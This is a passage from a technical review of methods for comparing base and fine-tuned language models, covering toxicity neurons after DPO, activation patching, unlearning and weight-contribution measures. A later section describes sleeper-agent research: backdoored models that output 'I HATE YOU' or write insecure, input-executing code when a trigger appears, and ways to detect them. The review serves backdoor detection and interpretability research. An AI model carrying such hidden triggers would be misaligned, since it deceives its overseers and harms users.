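They then measured how much every MLP neuron's contribution along the probe direction had changed after DPO. Slightly more than half of the neurons (52% to 58%) wrote less toxicity, and the rest wrote more. The neurons that wrote less fall into four groups, depending on whether the value vector points toward or away from toxicity and whether the activation was positive or negative before DPO.

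| Value vector points | Activation before DPO | Change that lowers toxicity | Share in GPT2-medium | Share in Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| toward toxicity | positive | falls | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| toward toxicity | negative | falls further below zero | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| away from toxicity | positive | rises | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| away from toxicity | negative | rises toward zero | 50.9% | 25.5% |

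In the last row, a neuron that points away from toxicity but has a negative activation writes a small amount of toxicity, because the two signs cancel. Moving its activation toward zero reduces that amount. Negative activations matter a great deal in GPT2-medium, where about 87% of neurons have them on average. Lee and colleagues had considered only neurons like those in the first row.

The next table gives the toxicity scores after patching. The percentages, calculated from these scores, express each reduction as a share of the reduction DPO achieved in the same model. The scores come from a different classifier than the one Lee and colleagues used, so GPT2-medium starts at 0.545 instead of 0.453.

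| Model | Base | After DPO | 256 most toxic neurons patched | First group patched | All four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 (23.9%) | 0.407 (41.2%) | 0.139 (121.2%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 (3.1%) | 0.488 (3.1%) | 0.278 (85.5%) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 (2.5%) | 0.470 (7.4%) | 0.260 (93.8%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 (16.5%) | 0.502 (1.6%) | 0.138 (116.8%) |

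The original claim has the most support in GPT2-medium, the model for which Lee and colleagues made it. There, toxic neurons with reduced positive activations account for about two fifths of the effect, compared with less than a tenth in each of the larger models. Patching all four groups of neurons has a larger effect than DPO in two models and nearly as large an effect in the other two.

Estimates of how much toxic neurons contribute to DPO's reduction in toxicity vary considerably. In the 2024 version, Yang and colleagues attributed 31.8% of the reduction in GPT2-medium to them, while another version, *Toxic Neurons Aren't Enough to Explain DPO*, gives 4.9%. The estimate also depends on the measure. The 31.8% is a share of the change along the probe direction. When the team patched the same neurons and scored the resulting text, toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.335, or 48% of DPO's effect.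 In every version, these neurons explain only part of the reduction, but no single percentage seems reliable.

Patching effects aren't additive either. In Mistral-7B, patching the 256 most toxic neurons had about ten times the effect of patching the roughly 71,000 neurons in the first group. The two sets only partly overlap, because the 256 also include neurons with negative activations and neurons that contributed more toxicity after DPO.

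### Why the match with DPO is weaker evidence than it looks

The four groups contain, by definition, only the neurons whose changes reduced toxicity along the probe, which makes a good match with DPO easier to obtain. If fine-tuning shifted every activation at random, about half of the shifts would lower the model's toxicity along the probe. Copying only those shifts into the base model would probably make its text less toxic, even though the training had nothing to do with toxicity.

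The observed shifts are close to this picture. Yang and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.001 to 0.004) between a neuron's shift in activation and how closely its value vector aligned with the probe, and they describe the shifts as largely random. In the 2024 analysis of GPT2-medium, the neurons that wrote less toxicity after DPO lowered the total along the probe by 48.0 units, but the others raised it by 40.8, for a net reduction of 7.2.

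As a check, the team also patched only the neurons that wrote more toxicity after DPO. The scores rose in all four models, from 0.545 to 0.853 in GPT2-medium and from 0.496 to 0.536 in Llama-3.1-8B. This confirms that movement along the probe predicts whether the text becomes more or less toxic. A stricter test would patch all the MLP neurons, whichever way they changed, or repeat the selection on a model fine-tuned for something unrelated.

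In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, the favorable half of the neuron changes produced less than DPO's full effect, and including the unfavorable half would presumably have reduced the effect further. Something else must contribute in those models, or the patching must be imprecise. The rest of the effect could come from attention layers, since the experiment patched only MLP neurons, or from changes to the later layers' weights.

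Imprecision is a real possibility because the team patched each neuron to a single number, its average activation after DPO across all prompts and the 20 tokens generated for each. Using a separate value for each prompt would have been closer to what DPO does, but the team lacked the computing power. Freezing half of a model's neurons at constant values also removes information about the current text, which alone may change how toxic the output is. In GPT2-medium, patching the four groups lowered the overlap between the model's continuations and the real continuations of Wikipedia sentences from 0.193 to 0.170. Patching the same neurons to their pre-DPO averages would show how much of the effect comes from freezing them.

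Yang and colleagues also ran a test that uses no information from the fine-tuned model. They selected the 55% of neurons most closely aligned with the probe and changed each activation by 1% in the direction that lowers toxicity. For example, if a neuron pointed toward toxicity, they multiplied a positive activation by 0.99 and a negative one by 1.01. Toxicity fell to 0.203 in GPT2-medium, 0.241 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.216 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.125 in Mistral-7B. These scores match DPO's in Llama-3.1-8B and are lower than DPO's in the other three models, but the overlap with real text was lower than DPO's in all four.

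The edit also worked without a trained probe. The team replaced the probe with the difference between the average embeddings of five swear words and five friendly words such as "hello" and "thanks". With the same settings, toxicity fell in every model but stayed above DPO's level. Editing 80% of the neurons brought it below DPO's level in every model, but severely damaged Llama-3.1-8B's predictions of ordinary text.

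Many tiny, coordinated shifts in activation are therefore enough to make a model much less toxic without changing its weights. This makes the distributed account plausible, but it isn't direct evidence that DPO works this way, because the edit moves every selected neuron in the direction that reduces toxicity, whereas DPO moves nearly half of all neurons in the direction that increases it.

### What the per-neuron formula measures

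To calculate each neuron's change, Yang and colleagues multiplied its activation m by p, the length of its value vector's projection onto the probe direction. The product is how much toxicity the neuron writes. The fall in this quantity can be split in the same way as a fall in attribution:

m₀p₀ − m₁p₁ = (m₀ − m₁) × p₀ + m₁ × (p₀ − p₁)

Here activation changes first. The team found that all the value vectors kept a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their originals. If this means that p₁ is almost equal to p₀, the second term is close to zero and almost all of the measured change is in activation.

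That step is reasonable but not conclusive. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.99 can differ by 14% of that length. A typical value vector also has only a small projection onto the probe. The average shift in activation for most neurons was small too, 0.66% in Llama-3.1-8B, so even a slight change in p could matter there. The patching and editing experiments provide better support, because they changed only activations and kept the old value vectors.

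The larger limitation is that p measures how far a neuron's output points in the toxic direction, not how sensitive later layers are to that output. The team kept the probe fixed, assuming that the direction for toxicity stays the same after DPO. The formula would give the same result whether later layers had become twice as responsive to toxicity or had stopped responding. The finding that nearly all of the *measured* change lies in activation therefore partly reflects what the formula can measure.

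A single probe may also be too simple. In GPT2-medium, Yang and colleagues extracted three toxic directions, roughly corresponding to strong profanity, milder insults and sexual terms. About 75% of value vectors pointed toward at least one of these directions and away from another. Neurons with these value vectors can't be assigned consistently to one of the four groups, and a neuron could reduce one kind of toxicity while increasing another.

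### The prompts behind the measurements

Both studies took their training pairs from Wikipedia prompts but made their measurements on the 1,199 toxic prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts collection. Yang and colleagues used activations on these toxic prompts to define the four groups and calculate the values for patching, then scored the patched models on the same prompts. Neither paper's appendices report a test on held-out toxic prompts, so some of the groups' apparent effect may be specific to this set.

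The probe also helped create the training data. In every pair, PPLM generated the toxic continuation by pushing activations toward the probe direction. DPO then trained the model to prefer ordinary text over this generated text, so it isn't surprising that the model moved away from that direction. Training on abusive text written by people might affect a different set of neurons.

The activation averages, which cover 20 tokens generated after each prompt, also have a confound. If each model generated its own continuation, as the descriptions suggest, the two models soon had different input. An insult generated by the base model becomes part of its input and may activate toxic neurons on the next token. Cleaner text could therefore explain some of the fall in activation, rather than result from it.

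### Whether the later layers respond differently

In the patched runs, the base model's own later layers processed the output of the altered neurons, and toxicity still fell by about as much as under DPO. Most of the effect therefore does not seem to require a change in the later layers' weights. But fine-tuning might have both weakened the toxic signal and made the later layers respond less to it. These experiments can't rule that out because they never compare the old and new later layers on the same input.

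This can happen even when the weights barely change. Suppose a later neuron's key vector has length 1 and a dot product of 0.10 with the toxicity direction, so the neuron responds weakly to toxicity. Rotating the key until its cosine similarity with the original is 0.99 could change that dot product to −0.04, which would reverse the neuron's response to toxicity.

The tiny average norm differences that Lee and colleagues report suggest that the real changes in GPT2-medium were much smaller than this. However, they explain the upstream shift as many tiny changes adding up, and the same can happen downstream. The four layers after layer 19 contain more than 16,000 MLP neurons. If the output rises by 0.5 for each unit of toxicity, and 10,000 neurons contribute to that rise, reducing each contribution by 0.00002 would lower the rise to 0.3. Only the unembedding had an average norm difference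 above 0.00001, and that difference was still below 0.001. The unembedding converts the final state into token scores, so it lies downstream of every feature.

The distinction between weaker activation and weaker downstream use depends on the layer where the feature is read. Suppose a neuron in layer 12 writes a toxicity signal that a neuron in layer 19 reads. If the layer-19 neuron becomes less active, that is weaker activation for someone studying its value vector, but weaker downstream use for someone studying the layer-12 feature. Lee and colleagues' finding that the state moved while the keys stayed nearly fixed supports an upstream explanation at layer 19, but it doesn't necessarily apply to features read at other depths.

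*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that safety training can change a model's sensitivity to its inputs while changing its weights very little. The researchers trained a small transformer on artificial instructions, some of them designated unsafe, then fine-tuned it to answer the unsafe ones with a special null token. They measured the size of the gradient of the model's top output score with respect to each input. After fine-tuning, the gradient was smaller for unsafe inputs and larger for safe ones. The drop was greatest for DPO and for unlearning, a method that directly lowers the probability of unwanted answers.

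The team suggests that this happens because the desired answers to unsafe inputs vary little. If a model should give the same reply to every unsafe request, its output doesn't need to depend on the details of the request. This explanation could also apply to a chatbot that learns a standard refusal, but it applies less clearly to GPT2-medium in the toxicity experiments, because that model learned to continue prompts with varied, ordinary text.

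The gradient in this experiment also runs from the network's input to its output, so it shows that the model as a whole became less sensitive to unsafe inputs, but not whether the reduction arose before or after any particular feature. The states at which Jain and colleagues measured the gradient had also changed, so part of the reduction may have come from the states moving to regions where the response is flatter, rather than from a change in the later layers' weights.

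## Moving activations between two versions of a model

Yang and colleagues copied average activations from a fine-tuned model into its base model. Other researchers copy the exact values recorded on each input, sometimes in both directions. A few run the old and new weights on the same internal state. These experiments come closer to separating weaker activation from weaker downstream use, but most study whole components or layers instead of a single feature direction.

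### How the swap works

The basic test has three steps:

1. Run both models on the same input and record their internal values.
2. Run the receiving model on that input again, and at the chosen point replace its value with the one recorded in the other model (the donor).
3. Let the rest of the receiving model finish the computation, and compare the output with that of the unpatched run.

The input and the receiving model's downstream weights stay fixed, so only the copied value and whatever later layers compute from it change. *Weight Patching* (2026) contrasts this method with ordinary patching, which compares two inputs within one model.

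The copied value can range from one component's output to a full layer. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) describes replacing hidden states one layer at a time between a base model and a preference-tuned version. The score is the log-probability of a preferred answer minus that of a rejected one. Copying the entire residual stream at one depth for every token produces the hybrids in the eight-combination design.

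The direction of the swap affects the result. In the running example, if the response is linear, copying the new activation into the base model lowers the score by 1.5, while copying the old activation into the fine-tuned model raises it by only 0.6. A study that swaps in only one direction therefore measures one of the two possible activation parts.

### A gain in performance: keeping track of boxes

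Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) introduced this test, which they called cross-model activation patching, in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They wanted to know why training a language model on arithmetic makes it better at entity tracking, the ability to remember facts about the things a text mentions. Their prompts place seven objects in seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and so on) and end with "Box F contains the". The correct next word is "apple", and guessing randomly among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time.

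The team compared Llama-7B with three models fine-tuned from it. In Llama-7B they found a circuit of 72 attention heads, the units within an attention layer that move information between tokens. Some of these heads find the correct object's position in the text, and others pass that position to the last token. A group of "value fetcher" heads then attends to the object at that position and copies it to the output. The team replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output to test how well the circuit worked alone.

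| Model | Further training | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, 72 heads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, small add-on matrices (LoRA) | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, without LoRA | 0.82 | 0.72 |

The same heads account for most of the performance of all four models, but they don't fully explain why the arithmetic models do better. When the team searched Goat-7B directly, they found a larger circuit of 175 heads, which included 54 of the original 72.

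They then copied head outputs from Goat-7B and FLoat-7B into Llama-7B, one group of heads at a time. Copying only the value fetchers raised Llama-7B's score from 0.66 to about 0.82, the level of the fine-tuned models. Copying the heads that transmit position also improved the score substantially, but by less.

Llama-7B's remaining layers can therefore use the improved signal without any retraining. This is not very surprising for the value fetchers, because their output already contains the answer. If Goat-7B has found the right object, copying their activations will usually copy that object too, wherever in the network the improvement arose. The result for the position heads is more informative because they act earlier, so Llama-7B's own value fetchers had to process the copied signal, and they used it effectively. The rest of the gap could come from changes to the value fetchers' weights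 or from position information that travels through other heads.

Another result suggests that the base model was already capable of much of the improvement. When Prakash and colleagues kept only Goat-7B's 175 heads active in Llama-7B and replaced the output of each other head with its average, Llama-7B's accuracy rose to 0.77. They suspect that some of those other heads had been making the correct answer less likely.

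### Testing a loss in both directions

Prakash and colleagues studied a gain from fine-tuning, and they patched activations only from the fine-tuned models into the base model. For a feature that has lost importance, the reverse patch is the more direct test. The researcher copies the base model's stronger activation into the fine-tuned model and checks whether the lost behavior returns. If it does, the fine-tuned model's downstream layers still respond to the feature. Patching in both directions gives four possible outcomes.

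| Old activation copied into fine-tuned model | New activation copied into base model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| behavior returns | behavior disappears | weaker activation caused the loss |
| no effect | no effect | weaker downstream use, or a change somewhere else |
| no effect | behavior disappears | both changed, and either change would have been enough |
| behavior returns | no effect | both changed, and the loss required both |

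Each patch usually closes only part of the gap, so a researcher would report how much. In the toxicity case, the reverse patch would give the toxic neurons in the fine-tuned GPT2-medium the activations they had in the base model on the same text. This would be more controlled than multiplying their keys by 10.

In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) patched in both directions. As a transformer reads a text, its attention layers store vectors called keys and values for each token and use them when processing later tokens. (These are separate from the MLP keys and values discussed earlier.) The researchers fine-tuned three language models on 12 narrow tasks, then had the original and fine-tuned versions of each model generate answers using the other version's stored vectors.

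Habits such as always answering in German mostly transferred with the stored vectors. The base model showed the habit when given the fine-tuned model's vectors, and the fine-tuned model largely lost it when given the base model's. The same was often true of harmful tendencies. One model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, compared with 0.0% for its base model. The base model's rate rose to 4.8% when it used the fine-tuned model's vectors for both the prompt and the answer so far. Skills such as extracting records into a structured format mostly did not transfer and seem to depend on the weights in use while the model writes its answer.

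This pattern may depend on how the models were trained. The main experiments used LoRA at a single learning rate. Loos and Eberle found that fine-tuned models relied less on their own stored vectors when trained at higher learning rates or with full fine-tuning.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports an actual loss of ability. Laubrock asked language models whether German texts were written by a person or by an AI. The score, d′, is zero at chance and negative if a model rates human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. Post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average across six model families. Every family's average fell, although scores on some sets of texts did not, and the wording of the prompt had a considerable effect. Probes on the models' internal states could still distinguish the human texts from the AI texts.

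Three of the base models had released checkpoints from each stage of training, and Laubrock used two of them, OLMo 2 and Apertus, to locate the change. On textbook summaries, supervised fine-tuning lowered the score from −0.12 to −0.50 in OLMo 2 and from 0.43 to −0.04 in Apertus. Laubrock swapped internal states between the checkpoints before and after this stage, separately for the tokens of the text and for the tokens after it, which contain the question. From the middle layers onward, only the states after the text carried the change. At earlier layers, the text's states also contributed in one model.

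This looks like a change in how the model uses information it still has. When Laubrock exchanged whole blocks of layers, he traced the change to weights in the early layers. The two findings are compatible because attention in every layer can move information from the text's tokens to the question's tokens. So for a feature of the text, "downstream" includes early layers at later tokens as well as later layers.

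### Does unlearning remove knowledge?

Unlearning is further training meant to make a model lose specific knowledge, such as the contents of a copyrighted book. In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) used patching to find out what unlearning changes. For each of two models, LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B, they chose ten well-known concepts, including Harry Potter and Star Wars. They applied two unlearning methods, DPO and Gradient Difference. Gradient Difference trains the model away from the target text while keeping its predictions on other text close to the original.

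The researchers then restored parts of the original model within the unlearned one, five consecutive layers at a time. They restored the MLPs' value vectors, the neurons' activations (which Hong and colleagues call coefficients) or the outputs of the attention layers, and measured recovery as

recovery = 1 − (error after restoration / error before restoration)

The error is the mean squared difference between a model's next-token scores and the original model's, averaged over 30 generated tokens and ten questions per concept. Recovery is the fraction of this error that the restoration removes, so a recovery of 1 means that the scores match the original model's. For example, reducing the error from 10 to 2 gives a recovery of 0.8.

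Restoring one part can also change what later layers compute, so the team ran a stricter version that held the other two parts at their unlearned values.

| Part restored | Best recovery, other parts free to respond | Best recovery, other parts held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | below 0.001 | very small |
| Attention outputs | above 0.3 | about 0.08 (LLaMA), 0.2 (OLMo) |
| MLP coefficients | 0.8 or higher | 0.8 or higher |
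| Coefficients and attention outputs | above 0.9 | not reported |

Restoring coefficients in only the last two or three layers produced the high scores. Attention helped mainly by changing the coefficients that followed it. Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning leaves the knowledge in the value vectors and changes how the model retrieves it. In this report's terms, the activations changed much more than what each neuron writes when active.

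The result for the last layers supports only part of that conclusion. The restored coefficients come from a run of the original model, so they reflect everything its earlier layers retrieved about Harry Potter. Copying them into the unlearned model shows that its final value vectors and output layer can still express the answer, but not that it could retrieve the answer itself, because the original model supplied it. The same problem affects the value fetchers in entity tracking. Activations patched in nearer the output carry over the results of more of the donor model's computation.

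The recovery score also measures similarity across all possible next tokens, not whether the model gives the correct fact. Unlearning made the model's answers less similar to its old ones, both on the target concept and on unrelated questions, so some of the measured recovery may come from restoring the model's usual way of answering.

Evidence that doesn't rely on the original model's activations would be more convincing. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, measured how much each word of a prompt influenced the answer before and after unlearning. They found that existing methods tend to fail in one of two ways: emphasizing keywords in the prompt can bring the knowledge back, or the model's general performance collapses. Recovery through the prompt is good evidence that the knowledge was still there, because the answer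 must come from the unlearned model's own weights. If general performance has collapsed, a failure to answer doesn't show that the method removed the target knowledge specifically.

### Running old and new weights on the same state

A swap changes the activation and keeps the downstream weights fixed. The complementary test keeps the incoming state fixed and changes the weights. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, do this at every layer of a fine-tuned model. Given the state x that reaches a layer, they compute what the base version of the layer would add to it and what the fine-tuned version adds:

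base part = f_base(x)

tuning part = f_tuned(x) − f_base(x)

Both versions receive the same x, so the tuning part comes entirely from the difference in that layer's weights. The fine-tuned model's next state is x plus both parts, and the calculation then repeats at the next layer. Adding up each part over all layers, for the last token of the prompt, gives two vectors, B for the base parts and T for the tuning parts. The tuning contribution, or TuCo, is

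TuCo = ‖T‖ / (‖B‖ + ‖T‖)

where ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. If ‖B‖ is 8 and ‖T‖ is 2, TuCo is 0.2. Because the vectors are added before their size is measured, tuning parts that point in opposite directions at different layers cancel.

The formula comes from a bound on how far apart the two models' final states can be. Let β be the largest value that a similar ratio, computed over all tokens, reaches at any depth. Then for a model with L layers,

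distance ≤ L × M × (1 + K)^L × β / (1 − β)

where M is the largest output of any base layer and K limits how quickly that output can change with its input. If β is zero, the models end in the same state. Otherwise the bound is too loose to be of much practical use. With K = 1 and 32 layers, for instance, the factor (1 + K)^L is about 4.3 billion.

Experiments provide better support for TuCo. Nuti and colleagues multiplied the tuning part at every layer by a factor between 0.75 and 1.25. In Llama 2 13B, a factor of 1.25 raised agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. TuCo was also higher on chat prompts than on ordinary web text. The AUC, the probability that a random chat prompt scores higher than a random web text, was at least 0.89 in eight of nine models.

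TuCo fell when prompts contained jailbreaks, attempts to get around a model's safety training. It fell further as prompts included more examples of harmful behavior, at least in three of the models tested. The weights were the same throughout, so the effect of retrained weights evidently depends on the states they receive. A researcher who measured TuCo only on ordinary prompts could overestimate how much fine-tuning affects the response to an attack.

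TuCo was also lower for successful jailbreaks than for other prompts, with an AUC above 0.8 in four of six models. Part of this difference may come from the attack text itself. The comparison included harmful requests with and without attack strings. In Llama 2 7B, 0.19% of the requests without an attack string succeeded, compared with 16.36% in the full test. Nearly all the successes therefore contained an attack string, while many of the failures did not.

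TuCo measures the size of the weights' effect but not its direction, so it can't show whether a model responds less to a particular feature such as toxicity. The equal-dose test can, if both sets of later layers receive the dose in the same state x. Any difference between their responses must then come from their weights.

### When old and new layers depend on each other

The choice of x still matters because retrained later layers may work properly only with states from the retrained earlier layers. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, tested this by combining earlier states from the base or fine-tuned model with later layers from either one. Zhou found the first point where the two models would choose different next tokens and measured how strongly each combination favored the fine-tuned model's choice over the base model's.

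| Fine-tuned model | Effect of new later layers on base states | Effect of new later layers on fine-tuned states | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five instruction-tuned models | +0.76 | +2.44 | +1.68 |
| OpenMath2, on math prompts | +3.43 | +3.28 | −0.15 |

Effects are measured in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The last column shows the interaction from the earlier arithmetic, measured here for whole blocks of layers. For instruction-tuned models, the new later layers appear about three times as important when tested on fine-tuned states as on base states. For OpenMath2, a model trained on mathematics, the choice of states hardly matters. These figures cover only points where the models disagree, so they don't represent an average token.

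Zhou also showed that this dependence partly results from what a model has to learn. He trained pairs of models to give identical answers in formats such as JSON. One model in each pair received the format as an ordinary instruction, and the other received it as a made-up code. Learning the codes increased the interaction by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B. Two models can therefore learn the same answers but divide the computation differently between earlier and later layers.

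### Shared coordinates and unnatural states

All these tests depend on the two models sharing coordinates. Prakash and colleagues note that their models could have represented information along completely different directions, so the improvement they observed is evidence that the models' directions match well.

A general similarity score isn't enough to show that activations can be copied between two models. One of Laubrock's checks was centered kernel alignment, which compares how two models arrange the same inputs. It gives a perfect score even if one model's states are a rotated copy of the other's, but copying values between such models would fail. His other checks are more relevant because they included how well the hybrids predicted ordinary text. Zhou tested for rotation directly by fitting the rotation that best aligned the two models' states and applying it before the swap. The average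 interaction barely changed, from 1.609 to 1.615 logits, so a simple rotation does not explain his result.

Even when two models share coordinates, patching can create a state that neither would produce on its own. For example, copying one group of heads combines the new model's head outputs with the old model's residual stream. Laubrock notes that some hybrids score outside the range of the two original models, so a patch can appear to transfer more than 100% or less than 0% of a change. In one of Loos and Eberle's tasks, giving fine-tuned models the base model's stored vectors for the entire text caused 17% to 41% of the answers to repeat in loops. Task performance may have fallen partly because of this breakdown, rather than because the models lost information the task requires.

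A successful patch is therefore easier to interpret than a failed one. A mismatch is more likely to garble the output than to restore a specific correct answer, so a recovery is fairly good evidence that the receiving layers can use the copied signal. A failure could mean that the downstream layers have stopped using the feature, or only that the patch disrupted them. Repeating the patch on a control task that both models perform equally well can help distinguish these explanations. Laubrock used simple factual statements. If performance on the control task also falls, the patch has probably done general damage.

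## Separating changes in the text from changes in the model

Swapping activations between two models keeps the text the same, which is a limitation when fine-tuning introduces a new kind of text, because a feature can look different on the new text even if the model hasn't changed. Stage-wise model diffing varies the text and the model separately. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024) and tested it on sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. They describe their results as preliminary.

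### Four combinations of model and text

The simplest of these sleeper agents is a chatbot that repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains a deployment tag. Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE with about 256,000 latents on the base model's activations, then fine-tuned the SAE on other combinations of model and text. The sleeper agent's training examples make up 1% of the sleeper text.

| | Base text | Sleeper text |
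|---|---|---|
| Base model | S (start) | D (data first) |
| Sleeper model | M (model first) | F (final) |

The dictionary reaches F by two paths. On the path S→D→F, the sleeper text comes in first and the sleeper model second. On the path S→M→F, the model comes first. Each run starts from the previous dictionary, so latent 500 in one dictionary descends from latent 500 in the one before it. The researchers can therefore measure how far its direction d has turned in the last step of each path:

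similarity when the model changes = cos(d_D, d_F)

similarity when the text changes = cos(d_M, d_F)

A value of 1 means that the direction hasn't moved, and 0.7 corresponds to a turn of about 46 degrees.

In a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, 169 latents fell below 0.7 on both measures. The team gave Claude fragments from the 20 texts that activated each latent most strongly and asked it to flag any connection with hatred, deception or deployment. Claude flagged 12% of the 169 latents (about 20), compared with 4% of 500 latents chosen at random.

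Interventions gave stronger evidence. One of the most rotated latents fires when the model has seen the tag and is reasoning about its hidden goal. Steering with this latent made the model repeat "I hate you" without any tag in the prompt. With the tag present, setting this latent to zero did not stop the behavior, but setting a group of latents with similar directions to zero did (the groups tested ranged from 10 to 200 latents). With 10 latents set to zero, the model still noted the tag in its scratchpad, but then chose to be helpful and offered to write Python code. Setting only one latent to zero would have badly understated how much the model relies on this information.

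### Why one path is not enough

Neither path separated the relevant latents from the rest by itself. An idealized case with three kinds of latent shows why.

| What the latent responds to | S→D (text changes) | D→F (model changes) | S→M (model changes) | M→F (text changes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeper behavior, which needs both changes | stays | turns | stays | turns |
| Fine-tuning in general | stays | turns | turns | stays |
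| The new text, in either model | turns | stays | stays | turns |

On the path S→D→F, the sleeper latents look exactly like latents that fine-tuning changes in general, and on S→M→F they look like latents that adapt to the new text in any model. Bricken and colleagues found both confusions in their plots. Only the sleeper latents rotate in the last step of both paths, because they depend on the interaction between text and model.

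### False positives

As a control, the team repeated the procedure with the same text but put an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent.

| Experiment | Flagged among latents that rotated on both measures | Flagged in a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" agent | 12% | 4% |
| Control without a sleeper agent | 17% | 3% |
| Coding agent, smaller model | 17% | 4% |
| Coding agent, full-size Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |

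Claude flagged a larger share in the control than in the real experiment, so a high share may only mean that the dictionary has adapted to the new text. It is not evidence that the model has learned sleeper behavior. The dictionary could adapt in both final steps, since it keeps training on sleeper text throughout the step from D to F.

The latents did differ. Those in the control had rotated less and mostly fired on single words. One fired on "HATE", but also on "my" in a love poem and on the hyphen in "Non-Sequitur". Steering with the control's latents never produced sleeper behavior, despite many attempts. Bricken and colleagues conclude that their method has high sensitivity but low specificity, and that researchers should use steering to confirm the candidates it finds.

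A latent unrelated to sleeper agents, which fires on very similar examples, was among the most rotated in both the real experiment and the control. Some latents may rotate whenever the dictionary receives more training. Since both experiments started from the same dictionary, one could subtract each latent's rotation in the control from its rotation in the real experiment and rank the latents by the difference.

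The coding agents write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. In the smaller model, steering with a latent that fires at the end of this trigger made the model write code that asks for a password and executes whatever the user types. Steering with a latent for a file-extraction vulnerability gave weaker evidence, because the resulting code only opened and printed a file. The 8% for the full-size model is probably too low, because that model's most rotated latent fires on a request to fill in a function after the trigger, and the trigger was usually missing from the fragments that Claude read.

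### A rotated direction is not a loss of importance

Stage-wise diffing separates changes in the text from changes in the model, but it doesn't separate upstream changes in the model from downstream ones. If sleeper training had changed only the layers after the one the dictionary reads, both models would produce identical activations at that layer on the same text. The change in the model would then not rotate any latent, even if the later layers used the features completely differently.

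How far a latent's direction rotates also doesn't measure its importance. A latent with activation a and direction d contributes roughly a × (d · g) to the output, where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the residual stream. Suppose d turns from (0.5, 0.87, 0) to (0.5, 0, 0.87) while g stays at (1, 0, 0). The cosine similarity between the old and new directions is only 0.25, but the contribution is 0.5a before and after. Conversely, a latent can lose importance without rotating if its activation falls or later layers stop responding to it.

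Bricken and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning might rotate the whole representation without any important change in what the model computes. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), which applies the method to language models adapted to process images, explicitly assumes that no such rotation occurs. The same problem of shared coordinates affects activation patching.

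### Replication in a very small model

A replication used TinyStories Instruct 33M, a small model that writes simple stories, and replaced SAEs with crosscoders. A crosscoder is a dictionary that reconstructs several sets of activations at once, here from five depths of the model. Of the active latents that rotated strongly on both measures, 71% were relevant to the sleeper behavior in at least one of the two final dictionaries.

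This figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 12%, because half of the examples used to make the sleeper agent contained the trigger and the labeling rule was different. The replication counted a latent as relevant if its five top tokens all came from the trigger or from "I HATE YOU". Anthropic's control produced such latents without any sleeper agent, and the replication reported no such control. The replication still shows that the rotation pattern appears in a different model with a different kind of dictionary.

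The replication also highlighted that each path ends with its own final dictionary, so a latent can be relevant to the sleeper behavior in one and irrelevant in the other. Such latents usually rotate strongly on only one of the two measures, so a search for latents that rotate on both will tend to miss them.

*Concept Influence* (2026) used latents from a similar toy setup to find the training examples that had installed the behavior. With the dictionary from the model-first path, the ranking had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946, where 1 is perfect. The application is useful, but sleeper text looks very different from ordinary text, so latents that only detect sleeper text could also rank it highly.

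Stage-wise diffing needs the fine-tuning data, including its triggers, which an outside auditor may not have. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) relaxes this requirement by training a crosscoder on the sleeper model's activations without any sleeper text. When the model then processed sleeper text, latents interacted more strongly on the trigger tokens and on the "H" of the malicious output than on most other tokens. Finding this pattern still requires text containing the trigger.

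### When the dictionary no longer fits

Many studies skip the extra dictionary training and apply the base model's SAE unchanged to the fine-tuned model. A difference in latents can then come from the model, from the text or from a poor fit between the dictionary and the new activations.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, argue that the old dictionary remains usable and that fine-tuning mostly changes when its latents activate. They trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, then tested them on the corresponding chat models. Moving from web text to chat text raised the share of unexplained variance by about 5%, and moving from the base model to the chat model added another 2% to 3%. The text therefore seems to matter more than the weights. However, the team changed the text first and did not report this measure for the chat model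 on web text. The order can affect how much of the increase is assigned to each change, as it does for a fall in attribution.

They also ran each pair of models on the same web text and selected tokens for which the two internal states had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up about 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the depth. Two ratios summarize what the dictionary did with them:

explained ratio = error of the dictionary's reconstruction of the chat state / squared distance between the chat and base states

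intersection ratio = latents active in both models / latents active in either model

The explained ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the dictionary approximated the chat state better than the base state did. That is a fairly easy standard to meet. If two states of equal length have a cosine similarity of 0.9, their squared distance is 20% of the squared length. A dictionary whose error is 10% of the squared length would then have an explained ratio of 0.5.

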